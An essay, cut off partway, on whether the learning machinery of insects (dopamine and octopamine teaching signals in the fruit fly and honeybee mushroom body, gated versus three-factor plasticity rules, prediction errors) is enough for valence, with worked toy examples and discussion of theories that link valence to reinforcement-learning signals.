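# Insect Learning and the Least That Valence Requires

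## Why look to insects for the simplest form of valence?

Valence is the goodness or badness of a state for the creature in it. Pain and nausea have negative valence, while relief and the taste of sugar to a hungry animal have positive valence. Psychologists treat valence as a basic dimension of emotion, and philosophers of mind disagree about what it consists in. Anyone who wants to know which animals can suffer needs some view about which brains can have it. One family of theories identifies valence with the chemical signals, such as dopamine, that help brains learn from reward, punishment and error, or with the errors those signals carry.

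Insects matter to such theories because they have signals of this kind in very small brains. A fruit fly quickly learns to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. Researchers can switch on chosen dopamine neurons in the fly with light and watch what it learns, which they can't do as precisely in humans. If valence needs only the mechanisms behind such learning, then a fly has what valence requires, and a short computer program may too. Some people will accept that conclusion, while others will take it as a sign that the theory has left something out.

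### Functional and felt valence

The word "valence" has been used in several ways. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, traces it to the 1930s, when the psychologist Edward Tolman chose it to translate Kurt Lewin's German term for the way an object invites an action. Valence was then a property of objects, which attract or repel. Later authors used the word for behaviour (approach or withdrawal), and others for how good or bad an emotion feels. Colombetti complains that writers switch between these uses without noticing. This is easy to do with insects, because a researcher who reports "positive valence" has usually measured approach.

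Functional valence is goodness or badness considered only in terms of how it affects what a creature seeks, avoids, chooses or learns. Felt valence involves experience, so the state is pleasant or unpleasant to be in. Someone eating ice cream knows that the taste is pleasant, but doesn't notice the reward signals to structures beneath the cortex that sugar and fat set off in the gut. The essay *Pleasure and Desire* counts these gut signals as unconscious pleasure. Whether or not "pleasure" is the right word, they are a case of functional valence without felt valence, in a creature that has both.

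In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) gives valence three functions: it lets a creature compare options, revises the creature's stored values, and draws attention. He thinks none of these requires consciousness. A memory can have positive valence before the person is aware of it, and that valence may be what brings the memory into awareness. He adds that researchers commonly attribute valence to every organism that can learn what is good and bad for it, including many insects and snails. The claim that insects have functional valence is therefore not very contentious. It is still unclear how little machinery functional valence requires and whether felt valence comes with it.

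### Learning from errors

Most of the theories start from a learning rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe how animals come to expect an outcome after a cue:

change in prediction = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. Suppose a bee smells an odour and then gets a drop of sugar water worth 1. The bee starts with a prediction of 0, and its learning rate is 0.5.

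- Trial 1: the error is 1 − 0 = 1, so the prediction rises by 0.5, to 0.5.
- Trial 2: the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction rises by 0.25, to 0.75.
- Trial 3: the error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the prediction rises by 0.125, to 0.875.

The error shrinks even though the amount of sugar stays the same. If the odour then comes without sugar, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the prediction drops by half. When two cues appear together, the rule adds their predictions before calculating the error. A light added to an odour that already fully predicts the sugar therefore gains no predictive value, because the error is zero.

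Rescorla and Wagner described behaviour, but a brain has to get the same result by changing synapses, the connections between neurons. Two kinds of rule for changing them appear often in the insect literature. Both involve a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine or octopamine that changes how neurons respond or learn.

- Gated rule: a synapse changes when its input neuron and a neuromodulator are active together, whatever the receiving neuron does.
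- Three-factor rule: a synapse changes only given activity in the input neuron, activity in the receiving neuron and a neuromodulator.

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the three-factor rule in two steps. Joint activity of the input and receiving neurons leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, the eligibility trace *e*, which then fades. The strength *w* of the synapse changes at the rate

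dw/dt = e × M(t)

where *M* stands for the neuromodulator. With no neuromodulator nothing changes, however often the two neurons fire together; with a negative *M*, a positive trace leads to a weaker synapse. The trace bridges the gap between a deed and its result, and for learned actions the theory predicts that it should last roughly 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. In the gated rule the input neuron sets the trace alone. (Some of the early theoretical work, Gerstner and colleagues note, left it unclear which of the two its authors had in mind.)

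Neither rule specifies what *M* carries. It could be reward minus expected reward, as in the bee's trials, or equally raw reward, punishment, surprise or novelty. A brain can therefore learn by the gated rule without computing an error anywhere, which affects what we can infer about valence from insects.

### Three versions of the error-based account

The error-based account of valence covers any theory on which valence consists in a teaching signal, a prediction error or the way errors change over time. These are different theories, though people who like one tend to like the others.

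The most permissive version identifies valence with the teaching signal, the activity that causes synapses to change:

valence = M

Berg (2026) argues in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* that a learner needs to register whether an outcome was better or worse relative to its goals, and that "the feeling is the signal that drives the learning". In his view, a system that registers an outcome as bad and uses this to avoid it in future already fits the description of negative valence. He thinks adding "but it feels nothing" is like accepting that the molecules are moving but denying that there is heat. A thermostat doesn't fit the description, because it compares the temperature with a set point but never changes how it responds. Berg accepts that a simple reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, does fit and is minimally conscious.

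The argument is weakest where it moves from "bad relative to a goal" to "feels bad". The first phrase describes functional valence. A critic can accept that functional valence is present and still ask whether felt valence is too. The critic need not be a dualist, because feeling may be a physical process that requires more than a signed number.

On a stricter version the identity of the signal does not matter, only the difference that it carries:

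valence = outcome − prediction

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives the fullest formula, defining an agent's happiness at each moment as r + γV(new) − V(old). *r* is the reward just received, *V(old)* and *V(new)* are the agent's estimates of the rewards to come before and after the latest news, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Computer scientists call this quantity the temporal difference error. It extends the Rescorla-Wagner error to outcomes further ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a plane passenger gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The passenger is unhappy by this definition because the drink's small reward is far outweighed by the drop in expected future rewards.

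Daswani and Leike argue against equating happiness with reward. A designer could add 10 to every reward without changing which actions are best, yet an agent whose happiness was its reward would become much happier for no reason. This is a good argument about programs, whose zero point is arbitrary, but a weaker one about animals because, as Carruthers observes, natural selection has fixed the value of food and the disvalue of injury. Daswani and Leike also compared models with human data, but they call the analysis inconclusive. Their error model correlated with people's reported happiness at 0.56, and a model built on cumulative reward at 0.59. They also set consciousness aside, so theirs is a theory of functional valence at most. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) goes further and treats emotions in general as manifestations of temporal difference errors,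 on the ground that both arise from evaluating a situation, alter later action and serve long-term survival. But these similarities in function don't establish that emotions and such errors are the same thing.

The closest philosophical view is Timothy Schroeder's. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation*, Schroeder (2001) holds that pleasure represents a change in how far the world satisfies one's desires, relative to a baseline that he thinks is something like an average over the past. In his later book *Three Faces of Desire*, he uses prior expectation as the baseline and holds that dopamine normally causes pleasure by acting on part of the cingulate cortex. This view supports insect valence less than it seems to, because the dopamine signal causes pleasure but is not itself the pleasure, and insects have no cingulate cortex for it to act on.

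The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that some pleasures are fully expected, an objection that applies to every theory of this type. A person who has the same good coffee every morning still enjoys it without being surprised. Daswani and Leike prove that, under their formula, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Berg wants to avoid this result, and holds that an agent that expects a large penalty and gets it feels bad with hardly any surprise. But his formula for evaluation in reinforcement learning is again the temporal difference error, which is near zero in that case.

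Carruthers puts valence before the error. In his account, an outcome first produces some degree of valence, the brain compares this with the valence it expected, and a mismatch produces an error signal that revises the stored value. Valence is then the "outcome" term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. This account fits the coffee example, because the coffee's valence is as high as ever and only the error has gone. If this order is right, an insect neuron that signals only prediction error is the wrong place to look for valence, and one that responds to sugar whether or not the animal expected it is a better candidate.

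The remaining version looks at errors over time, and it comes in two forms that agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define

valence = −F′(t)

where *F* is free energy, a measure that sets an upper limit on how surprising a creature's sensations are under its own model of the world, and *F′* is the rate at which it changes. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy goes up and down with the size of the prediction error. A state is good while the error shrinks and bad while it grows. The authors add the acceleration to get particular emotions (hope when free energy falls faster and faster, fear when it rises faster and faster), and they give valence a use: negative valence speeds up learning, positive valence slows it down.

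Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, keep the sign of each error and propose that mood tracks whether rewards have lately beaten or missed expectations. *Navigating Uncertainty* gives the equation, after Eldar and Niv:

new mood = old mood + rate × (latest error − old mood)

Mood is a running average of surprises, so an old surprise fades as new ones come in. A further step keeps mood between −1 and 1. Mood in turn alters how large the next reward seems. Eldar and colleagues explain the benefit with an animal foraging among fruit trees. If several trees in a row have more fruit than expected, spring is probably coming, and a good mood lets the animal raise its expectations of all the trees faster than it could by learning about each one separately.

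This form has the best human evidence. In a gambling task that 18,420 people played on their phones, reported happiness followed how far results exceeded expectations more closely than it followed total winnings. In the laboratory, winning or losing $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw changed which slot machines people later preferred, but only among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable. More recent results are mixed. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* again finds that reward prediction errors, the differences between actual and expected rewards, weigh more than expected values in a model that has terms for both. But in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, happiness followed the information that people needed to learn the task, and the size of the reward made no difference. Moods therefore seem to be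 related to learning, but a plain average of reward prediction errors is too simple to explain them.

The bee's trials show how far the versions differ. The table assumes that the teaching signal responds only to sugar, and that mood starts at 0 and changes at a rate of 0.5. It uses the size of the error as a proxy for free energy.

| Trial | Teaching signal | Signed error | Running average of errors | Change in free energy |
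|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sugar | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | rises: bad |
| 2, sugar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | falls: good |
| 3, sugar | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | falls: good |
| 4, no sugar | 0 | −0.875 | −0.25 | rises: bad |

The oddest entry is at the top right, where an unexpected drop of sugar counts as bad. Joffily and Coricelli can account for this because their framework treats a creature's desires as expectations, so a hungry bee expects at some level to be fed. They compute valence separately at each level of the creature's model, so the same drop can be bad at one level and good at another. This solves the problem only if the bee has a layered model of its world, which requires much more machinery than a gated synapse.

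### The argument from insects

Put together, these theories suggest a short argument.

1. Insects have the machinery: neuromodulators that gate learning and, it may be, prediction errors.
2. Insects show signs of valence.
3. So that machinery may be enough for valence.
4. So a small artificial learner with the same machinery may have valence too.

Insects are a good place to look for the simplest form of valence because their brains are so small. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A honeybee has somewhat under a million, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, and a fruit fly larva about 3,000 in its brain. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 in its whole body. All of these animals learn from good and bad outcomes. If a larva has valence, then valence requires no more than about 3,000 neurons.

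Each step can fail separately. Insects may learn from rewards and punishments without computing errors, in which case the teaching-signal version could still apply to them but the signed-error version could not. The signs of valence may also be signs of functional valence only. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) is more sympathetic to insect minds than most papers, but it holds that basic associative learning falls well short of what is needed to diagnose consciousness, and it looks to other behaviour for support.

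The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a gated learning rule is sufficient for valence. A bee that has both also has hunger, a body to keep alive and many other circuits, and valence could depend on any of these. Experiments can narrow the possibilities by silencing one set of neurons or by finding an animal that has the rule and little else, but finding the rule and valence together in a bee doesn't show that the rule is enough.

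A program can run the gated rule exactly in a few lines of code. Berg would attribute a little feeling to the program if it used the rule to improve its own behaviour. Anyone who finds that conclusion hasty has to name something the bee has and the program lacks, and give a reason to think valence depends on it.

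## How do dopamine and octopamine teach an insect what is good or bad?

In the usual test of fly learning, flies smell one odour while they get electric shocks, and then a second odour without shocks. The experimenter then puts them at the junction of a T-shaped maze with one odour coming down each arm, and most walk away from the odour that came with the shocks. If they got sugar instead of shocks, most walk towards the odour that came with the sugar. They can still do this more than a day later.

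A shock makes a fly freeze, but a fly trained to associate an odour with shock turns and heads for where the odour is weaker. Similarly, sugar makes a fly eat, while an odour that predicts sugar makes it steer towards the source. *Beyond prediction error* (Webb, 2024), a survey of computer models of insect learning, describes these differences in response and notes that most researchers now think the fly links the odour to a predicted value. That value then affects behaviour in whatever way suits the fly's needs at the time. This is functional valence, and researchers can say in some detail where in the brain the fly stores it.

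### From an odour to a shock

The mushroom bodies are a pair of brain structures in which insects link smells and other cues to good or bad outcomes. In fruit flies, smell signals arrive through about 50 types of neuron, which connect to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic of the Drosophila Early Olfactory System* (Lazar and Zhou, 2026) describes this wiring as largely random, and it differs from fly to fly. Each odour makes about 5% of the Kenyon cells fire, or about 100 per side. Because so few fire, the sets for two odours usually overlap only a little, so a fly can learn about one odour without learning the same thing about every other.

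The fibres of the Kenyon cells run in three bundles, each crossing five compartments, for a total of 15 compartments on each side. A compartment is a stretch of the bundle where particular output neurons receive signals from the Kenyon cells and particular dopamine neurons release dopamine. There are about 35 output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Each Kenyon cell forms synapses in several compartments, so it excites output neurons with opposite effects. *Skewing information flow through pre- and postsynaptic plasticity in the mushroom bodies of Drosophila* (Pribbenow and Owald, 2024) describes what fly researchers call the skew model, in which the fly's response to an odour depends on the balance between the two kinds of output, and learning shifts that balance.

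Suppose a fly smells an odour and then gets a shock. The odour makes about a hundred Kenyon cells fire. The shock excites dopamine neurons of the PPL1 cluster, which release dopamine into compartments whose output neurons promote approach. The dopamine reaches all the Kenyon cell fibres in those compartments, but it weakens only the synapses of cells that have just fired. When the odour returns, its Kenyon cells excite the approach-promoting output neurons less than before, and the avoidance-promoting ones at least as much as before. The drive to avoid the odour is now stronger than the drive to approach it, so the fly turns away.

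The γ1pedc compartment shows most clearly that a dopamine neuron and its partner output neuron have opposite signs. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection in Drosophila* reports that flies moved towards places where light switched on the γ1pedc output neuron. But switching on the compartment's dopamine neuron while flies smelled an odour taught them to avoid that odour. The same dopamine neuron also helps to teach avoidance when the punishment is a bitter taste and when the cue is visual, so it looks more like a general signal for bad outcomes than a shock detector.

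Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, recorded the synaptic weakening. Instead of using shock, they paired an odour with direct activation of chosen dopamine neurons. The flies learned, and the synapses onto the output neuron weakened specifically for that odour. When two odours activated many of the same Kenyon cells, both the weakening and the learned behaviour carried over from one odour to the other. *Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons of the Drosophila mushroom body γ-lobe* found a reduced response in the γ1pedc output neuron after just one pairing of odour and shock.

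In *Cyclic nucleotide-induced bidirectional long-term synaptic plasticity in Drosophila mushroom body*, Yamada, Davidson and Hige (2024) studied fly brains outside the body. They made a random 3–7% of one class of Kenyon cells sensitive to light, about as many as an odour would excite, and puffed dopamine onto γ1pedc through a fine pipette. After one minute of light flashes together with dopamine, the current that the Kenyon cells evoked in the output neuron had dropped by 55% on average, and it stayed down for at least 17 minutes. Neither dopamine nor the flashes alone changed the current. A drug that blocks one family of dopamine receptors abolished the effect.

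This is an almost pure example of the gated rule, and it is a difficult case for the most permissive error-based account, on which valence is the teaching signal. A brain in a dish, with no body and no shock, received the signal, and its synapses changed as they would in a fly learning to avoid something. It is unclear whether anything was bad for that brain. Berg could fairly reply that nothing in the dish uses the change to behave better later, but then valence depends on what an animal does with the signal as well as on the signal itself.

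Flies with mutations in two genes, *dunce* and *rutabaga*, learn badly, and both genes affect cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside cells. Biologists long supposed that the *rutabaga* enzyme detects the coincidence of odour and punishment by making extra cyclic AMP when a Kenyon cell fires just as dopamine arrives. But Yamada and colleagues found that dopamine raised cyclic AMP as much in silent Kenyon cells as in active ones. A drug that raises cyclic AMP directly had no lasting effect on the Kenyon cells' side of the synapse unless the cells were also firing. The coincidence must therefore matter at some later chemical step. Biologists were surprised that these synapses weaken, partly because cyclic AMP strengthens synapses nearly everywhere else they have looked.

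### Sugar, and the question of sign

Learning about sugar works in much the same way but in other compartments. Sugar excites PAM dopamine neurons, which release dopamine where the output neurons promote avoidance. This weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to those output neurons, making the insect more likely to approach the odour. In *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior in Drosophila*, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) identified M4/6, a group of output neurons in this part of the mushroom body. Pribbenow and Owald describe one type in the group that responds less to an odour after training with sugar and more after training with shock. At least part of the increase is indirect, because shock training weakens another output neuron that normally inhibits the group.

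Learning from reward and learning from punishment both use dopamine, and in the standard account both weaken synapses. A neuroscientist who saw dopamine reach a single synapse and weaken it could not tell whether the fly was getting sugar or a shock. The difference is which output neuron the synapse connects to and what that neuron makes the fly do.

In the formula valence = M, M is a single signed quantity, positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. The fly doesn't seem to have such a quantity. It has one set of dopamine neurons for good outcomes and another for bad ones, and the sign depends on how those neurons are wired. A defender of the formula can give each compartment its own M, with a plus or minus sign that depends on what its output neurons do. That works, but the teaching signal then has valence only because of its place in a larger circuit, and the theory has to include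 approach and avoidance as well as chemistry.

Having 15 compartments instead of two also lets the fly store several memories of the same event. Compartments differ in how long their memories last, and hunger affects which output pathways can influence the fly's behaviour. Even one output neuron can hold memories with different lifetimes. Yamada and colleagues found that the synapses from a different class of Kenyon cell onto the γ1pedc neuron weakened even more, by 82%, but had recovered after about ten minutes.

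The standard account, in which active synapses weaken, is also a simplification. It is true of total transmitter release but false of many individual release sites. Davidson, Kaushik and Hige (2023), in *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons*, measured how much transmitter the Kenyon cells released after an odour had been paired with dopamine. Release fell only in the compartments whose dopamine neurons they had switched on, as the account predicts. But the calcium signals that normally drive release had dropped at individual sites that responded strongly to the odour and risen at those that responded weakly.

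### An example with four Kenyon cells

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy brain with four Kenyon cells, K1 to K4, and two output neurons, one for approach and one for avoidance. Each Kenyon cell connects to both output neurons with a strength of 1. The model in *Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body* has the same plan with 2,000 Kenyon cells. The activity of an output neuron is the sum of the strengths of its synapses from whichever Kenyon cells are firing, and the fly acts on the difference:

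balance = approach activity − avoidance activity

Each synapse follows a gated rule:

change in strength = −0.4 × Kenyon cell activity × dopamine

Kenyon cell activity and dopamine are each either 0 or 1, and synaptic strength can't fall below 0. Shock brings dopamine only to the synapses on the approach neuron, and sugar only to those on the avoidance neuron. Odour A makes K1 and K2 fire. The table gives the toy fly's response to odour A after different kinds of training.

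| Training with odour A | Approach activity | Avoidance activity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shock, once | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Shock, twice | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Sugar, twice | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Shock twice, then sugar twice | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the fly that had two shocks, each synapse from K1 and K2 onto the approach neuron has gone from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, so odour A now gives an approach activity of 0.4. Odour B, which makes K3 and K4 fire, still has a balance of 0 because those cells were silent during the shocks. An odour that makes K2 and K3 fire gives an approach activity of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and a balance of −0.8. The fly has never met this odour, but avoids it half as strongly as odour A.

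A third shock would bring the two synapses to 0, and after that nothing more could happen to them. This is a different way of levelling off from the one in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, where the bee's learning slowed because it had come to expect the sugar. The toy fly never compares an outcome with a prediction. (Real output neurons connect back to dopamine neurons, which may allow such a comparison.)

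In the bottom row, the fly has both a good and a bad memory of odour A, yet it treats the odour as it would one it had never smelled. Someone who only watched the fly walk would call the odour neutral, which is right if valence is the balance of the two memories. If each memory counts separately, the odour has two valences that cancel out in behaviour, and one would have to look at the synapses to detect them.

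### When the dopamine comes first

The toy rule leaves out time, but in real flies the order of events can reverse what the fly learns. In *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning*, Handler, Graham and colleagues (2019) changed the order of an odour and a burst of dopamine from trial to trial while recording the flies' behaviour and neural activity. The synapses weakened when dopamine followed the odour and strengthened when it came first, and the flies' learned attraction to the odour reversed too.

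A fading trace of the kind that Gerstner and colleagues describe explains part of this. *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* writes the rule for a simulated larva as

Δw = −α × e × R

where Δw is the change in the strength of a synapse, α is the learning rate and R is the dopamine signal. The trace e jumps to 1 when the Kenyon cell fires and then decays. If dopamine comes soon after the odour, e is still high and the synapse weakens. If it comes much later, e has decayed and nothing happens. But when dopamine comes before the odour, e is 0 and the formula predicts no change, whereas the real synapse gets stronger. Something in the Kenyon cell must therefore respond to the opposite order, and Handler and colleagues traced the two effects to two different dopamine receptors.

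Order matters in the same way when flies learn from shocks. In *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body*, flies that were shocked in the pauses between puffs of odour, rather than during the puffs, learned to approach the odour instead of avoiding it. The paper proposes that some Kenyon cells fire when an odour starts and others when it stops. If the shock comes during the odour, the start cells fire before the dopamine and their synapses weaken, while the stop cells fire after it and their synapses strengthen. Shocks in the pauses have the opposite effect on each set of synapses.

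It makes sense for a fly to like an odour that reliably comes after a shock, because the odour then means that the shock is over. This is probably compatible with PPL1 dopamine signalling something bad, since the shock is bad in either order, and the order determines only what the odour indicates about it. But nobody can infer valence from the change in a synapse, because the same neuron, firing for the same shock, can train the fly to avoid an odour or to approach it. Being able to reverse a lesson is also useful. Vanessa Ruta, senior author on the Handler paper, says in the New York Stem Cell Foundation article *In Determining Disgust vs. Attraction, Timing is Everything* that animals in a changing world benefit from keeping the associations that turn out to be predictive and dropping the rest.

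### The octopamine story

The search for reward neurons in insects began with octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, in honeybees. A hungry bee sticks out its proboscis, its drinking tube, when sugar touches its antennae. After a few pairings of an odour with sugar, it does so for the odour alone. In 1993 Martin Hammer published an experiment on a single bee neuron, VUMmx1, which contains octopamine. The neuron responds strongly to sugar, keeps firing for some time, and branches into several areas that process smells. Hammer let a bee smell an odour and then passed current into the neuron to make it fire. The bee learned to respond to the odour without ever receiving sugar with it. Hammer and Randolf Menzel later got the same result by injecting octopamine into the brain after an odour.

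One neuron could thus substitute for sugar in learning. The experiment measured only the bee's later response to the odour, so it doesn't show whether the bee felt anything like the pleasure of sugar. VUMmx1 is also reputed to be an error neuron, one that responds less to sugar when the bee expects it. Webb checked the sources and found that this was a hypothesis in the early papers, not a measured result. The only published evidence was one example recording in a later review.

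The octopamine neuron VUMmx1 branches into the input side of the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells receive smell signals, and not into the compartments where they contact output neurons. As Webb points out, a change on the input side affects all the output neurons alike. It could make a bee respond more strongly to an odour, but it could not by itself make the odour good as opposed to bad. That distinction is presumably learned later in the pathway, and Pribbenow and Owald note that bees also have changeable synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons.

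In 2003 Martin Schwaerzel and colleagues tested the roles of octopamine and dopamine in flies. Flies that could not make octopamine learned about shock but not about sugar. When the team blocked the output of dopamine neurons during training, the flies learned about sugar but not about shock. For some years afterward, biologists regarded octopamine as the insect chemical for reward and dopamine as the one for punishment. This seemed to set insects apart from mammals, in which dopamine was known for its role in reward.

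The earlier, simpler answer depended on a genetic tool that reached most of the PPL1 neurons but few of the PAM neurons. In 2012 Chang Liu and colleagues found that sugar excites PAM neurons, that flies need them to learn about sugar, and that activating them together with an odour makes flies approach the odour later. The same year, Christopher Burke and colleagues found that activating octopamine neurons could replace sugar in training, as in Hammer's bee, but only if the signal could pass through dopamine neurons. In flies, then, octopamine helps signal that something is sweet, and dopamine neurons downstream of it change the synapses.

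Octopamine, too, is no longer linked only to reward. *An octopamine-specific GRAB sensor reveals a monoamine relay circuitry that boosts aversive learning* reports that flies unable to make octopamine, and flies with silenced octopamine neurons, were clearly worse than normal flies at learning that an odour came with shock. This seems to conflict with the 2003 result, in which flies without octopamine learned about shock normally. The simplest reading is that octopamine boosts this kind of learning but isn't essential to it.

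The early account, in which octopamine signals reward and dopamine signals punishment, may fit bees better than flies. *When the society dictates food search* (Carvalho da Silva, Bestea and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that octopamine carries the sugar signal in bee learning, and that bees learn poorly about shock when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. More recent experiments also link dopamine to how much bees want food. The paper suggests that separate groups of dopamine neurons may handle learning about shock and wanting food, as they do in flies. It is less clear whether the octopamine signal in bees passes through dopamine neurons before reaching the synapses.

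This history suggests that valence may not have a reliable chemical marker. Finding dopamine or octopamine in an animal's brain is some evidence that the animal can learn from good and bad outcomes. But it doesn't show which outcomes are good or which of the two chemicals changes the synapses, because that depends on the neurons and the species.

### Does the rule have two factors or three?

*An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body of Drosophila melanogaster* observes that the learning mechanism with the best evidence in flies needs only Kenyon cell activity and dopamine. Many computer models of insects instead use a three-factor rule, which also requires the receiving neuron to be active. Writers who want a learning-based criterion for valence sometimes choose this three-factor rule, which flies may not meet.

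The term "two-factor rule" has two meanings. In most of neuroscience it refers to Donald Hebb's rule, in which a synapse changes when its input neuron and its receiving neuron are active together, without a neuromodulator. *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* uses the term in this sense. Models of the mushroom body use it for the gated rule, in which the change depends on the input neuron and dopamine. Webb calls the gated rule "Kandelian", after Eric Kandel's work on the sea slug *Aplysia*, and complains that many papers describe it as "Hebbian" or "anti-Hebbian" although the receiving neuron plays no part in it.

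For learning about shock, three kinds of evidence favour the gated rule.

- Behaviour: several groups stopped Kenyon cells from releasing transmitter during training and let them recover before the test. The output neurons got little or no signal from the Kenyon cells while the flies were learning, yet the flies remembered the shock. Pribbenow, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses underlies the induction and expression of appetitive and familiarity memories*, repeated this with a heat-sensitive protein that blocks release at 32°C. Thirty minutes after training, the flies' memory did not differ significantly from that of the control groups.
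- Recordings from flies: Hige and colleagues call the weakening "heterosynaptic", which means that a signal from a third neuron brings it about. The output neuron doesn't have to fire.
- The brain in the dish: the pipette that Yamada and colleagues recorded with also filled the output neuron with QX-314, a drug that blocks the channels a neuron needs in order to fire. The synapses weakened all the same.

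Webb uses this kind of evidence to distinguish gated learning from three-factor learning. The gated rule is clearly the better description of the fly's shock memories.

Sugar learning is harder to classify. When Pribbenow and colleagues stopped the Kenyon cells from releasing transmitter during training with sugar, the flies remembered nothing. But Kenyon cells connect to dopamine neurons as well as output neurons, so silencing them might have weakened the teaching signal. The researchers then reduced α5, one component of the transmitter receptor, in only the M4/6 output neurons. Those flies learned poorly about sugar but normally about shock. Blocking the M4/6 neurons' output during training didn't impair learning, so the problem doesn't seem to lie further along the circuit. It seems that flies can learn about sugar only if the M4/6 neurons receive the Kenyon cells' transmitter.

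The receiving neurons apparently do not also have to fire. In another experiment on brains removed from flies, Pribbenow and colleagues used puffs of acetylcholine, the transmitter that Kenyon cells release, in place of input from the Kenyon cells, and used light to make the dopamine neurons release dopamine. The combination produced a lasting change in how an M4/6 neuron responded to acetylcholine, even though the bath contained tetrodotoxin, which prevents ordinary firing. If the third factor, activity in the receiving neuron, has to be firing, then the rule is still gated, but if activating the neuron's receptors is enough, sugar learning may follow a three-factor rule.

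Locusts give the clearest case of a three-factor rule in insects. In 2007, Stijn Cassenaer and Gilles Laurent reported that synapses between locust Kenyon cells and output neurons change according to the exact timing of spikes in the two cells. Here the output neuron must fire, and the two spikes must fall within about 25 milliseconds of each other, according to *Synaptic Learning Rules and Sparse Coding in a Model Sensory System*. In 2012, Cassenaer and Laurent showed that a neuromodulator controls the effect.

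The fly's rule doesn't fit the two-factor description perfectly either. *An incentive circuit* cites evidence that some fly synapses change when the Kenyon cells are silent, which neither a gated rule nor a three-factor rule allows. Some dopamine neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that sets off an opposing reaction. Yamada and colleagues imitated that reaction with a drug, and the synapses slowly grew stronger, but only after three rounds of pairing the drug with Kenyon cell activity. "Gated" therefore describes only the main effect of dopamine in flies.

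These details matter when people use them to draw conclusions about feeling. If valence requires a three-factor rule, and "activity" means firing, then locusts qualify and fruit flies, on present evidence, do not. If activated receptors also count as activity, the fly may qualify when it learns about sugar but not when it learns about shock, so it could have good states and no bad ones. It is hard to believe that an animal's capacity for bad states depends on which side of a synapse undergoes a chemical change.

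The obvious fix is to accept the gated rule as well, so that flies qualify, but then the sea slug and a few lines of computer code qualify too. Some people will accept this, but it gives up the feature that made three-factor learning attractive. A three-factor rule can link an outcome to something the animal did, because the trace forms only at synapses where the receiving neuron was active too. A gated rule requires only that a cue and an outcome occur close together, as they did for Hammer's bee, which did nothing to cause the current in VUMmx1. This difference matters much more to a theorist who thinks valence is for judging an animal's own actions than to one who thinks it is for judging what happens to the animal.

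Anatomy can also do what the third factor does. In a brain with many output neurons, a learning rule must pick out the ones to change. A three-factor rule picks those that were active, whereas in the fly the choice depends on which compartment receives dopamine. Webb describes a model of ants' route memory with only one output neuron, so no choice is needed. The model worked with a three-factor rule, but its builders found that the simulated ant could learn the same thing and still get home with a two-factor rule, which does not require the output neuron to be active.

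## Do insect dopamine neurons signal errors, or only rewards and punishments?

The toy fly with four Kenyon cells had a teaching signal but no prediction errors, so a tenth shock would have released as much dopamine as the first. If real flies work like this, the signed-error version of the error-based account, in which valence is outcome minus prediction, does not apply to them.

Three observations would point to an error signal:

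- Dopamine neurons respond less to sugar or shock as the animal comes to expect it.
- Their response moves to the cue. Once an odour reliably comes before sugar, the odour is the news and the sugar is not.
- When the expected outcome fails to come, the neurons fire less than usual, or neurons of the opposite kind become active.

Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that dopamine neurons in mice surge in activity when an experience exceeds expectations and fall silent when it disappoints. A rival account, that these neurons track causal relations, has not been ruled out.

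All of these results have simpler explanations. A response that shrinks over ten shocks may only show that the fly is getting used to shocks, so the experiment needs a control group that gets the same odours and shocks at separate times. A growing response to the odour may mean that the odour now counts as bad, even if nothing in the brain subtracts the predicted shock from the actual one. The best test is to omit an expected shock or reward, because a neuron that signals only rewards and punishments should not respond to the omission.

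### How two sets of neurons can make an error

*Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) models how the fly's mushroom body could compute errors. The model reduces the mushroom body's 15 compartments to two. It has one output neuron for approach and one for avoidance, and one dopamine neuron for reward (representing the PAM cluster) and one for punishment (representing PPL1).

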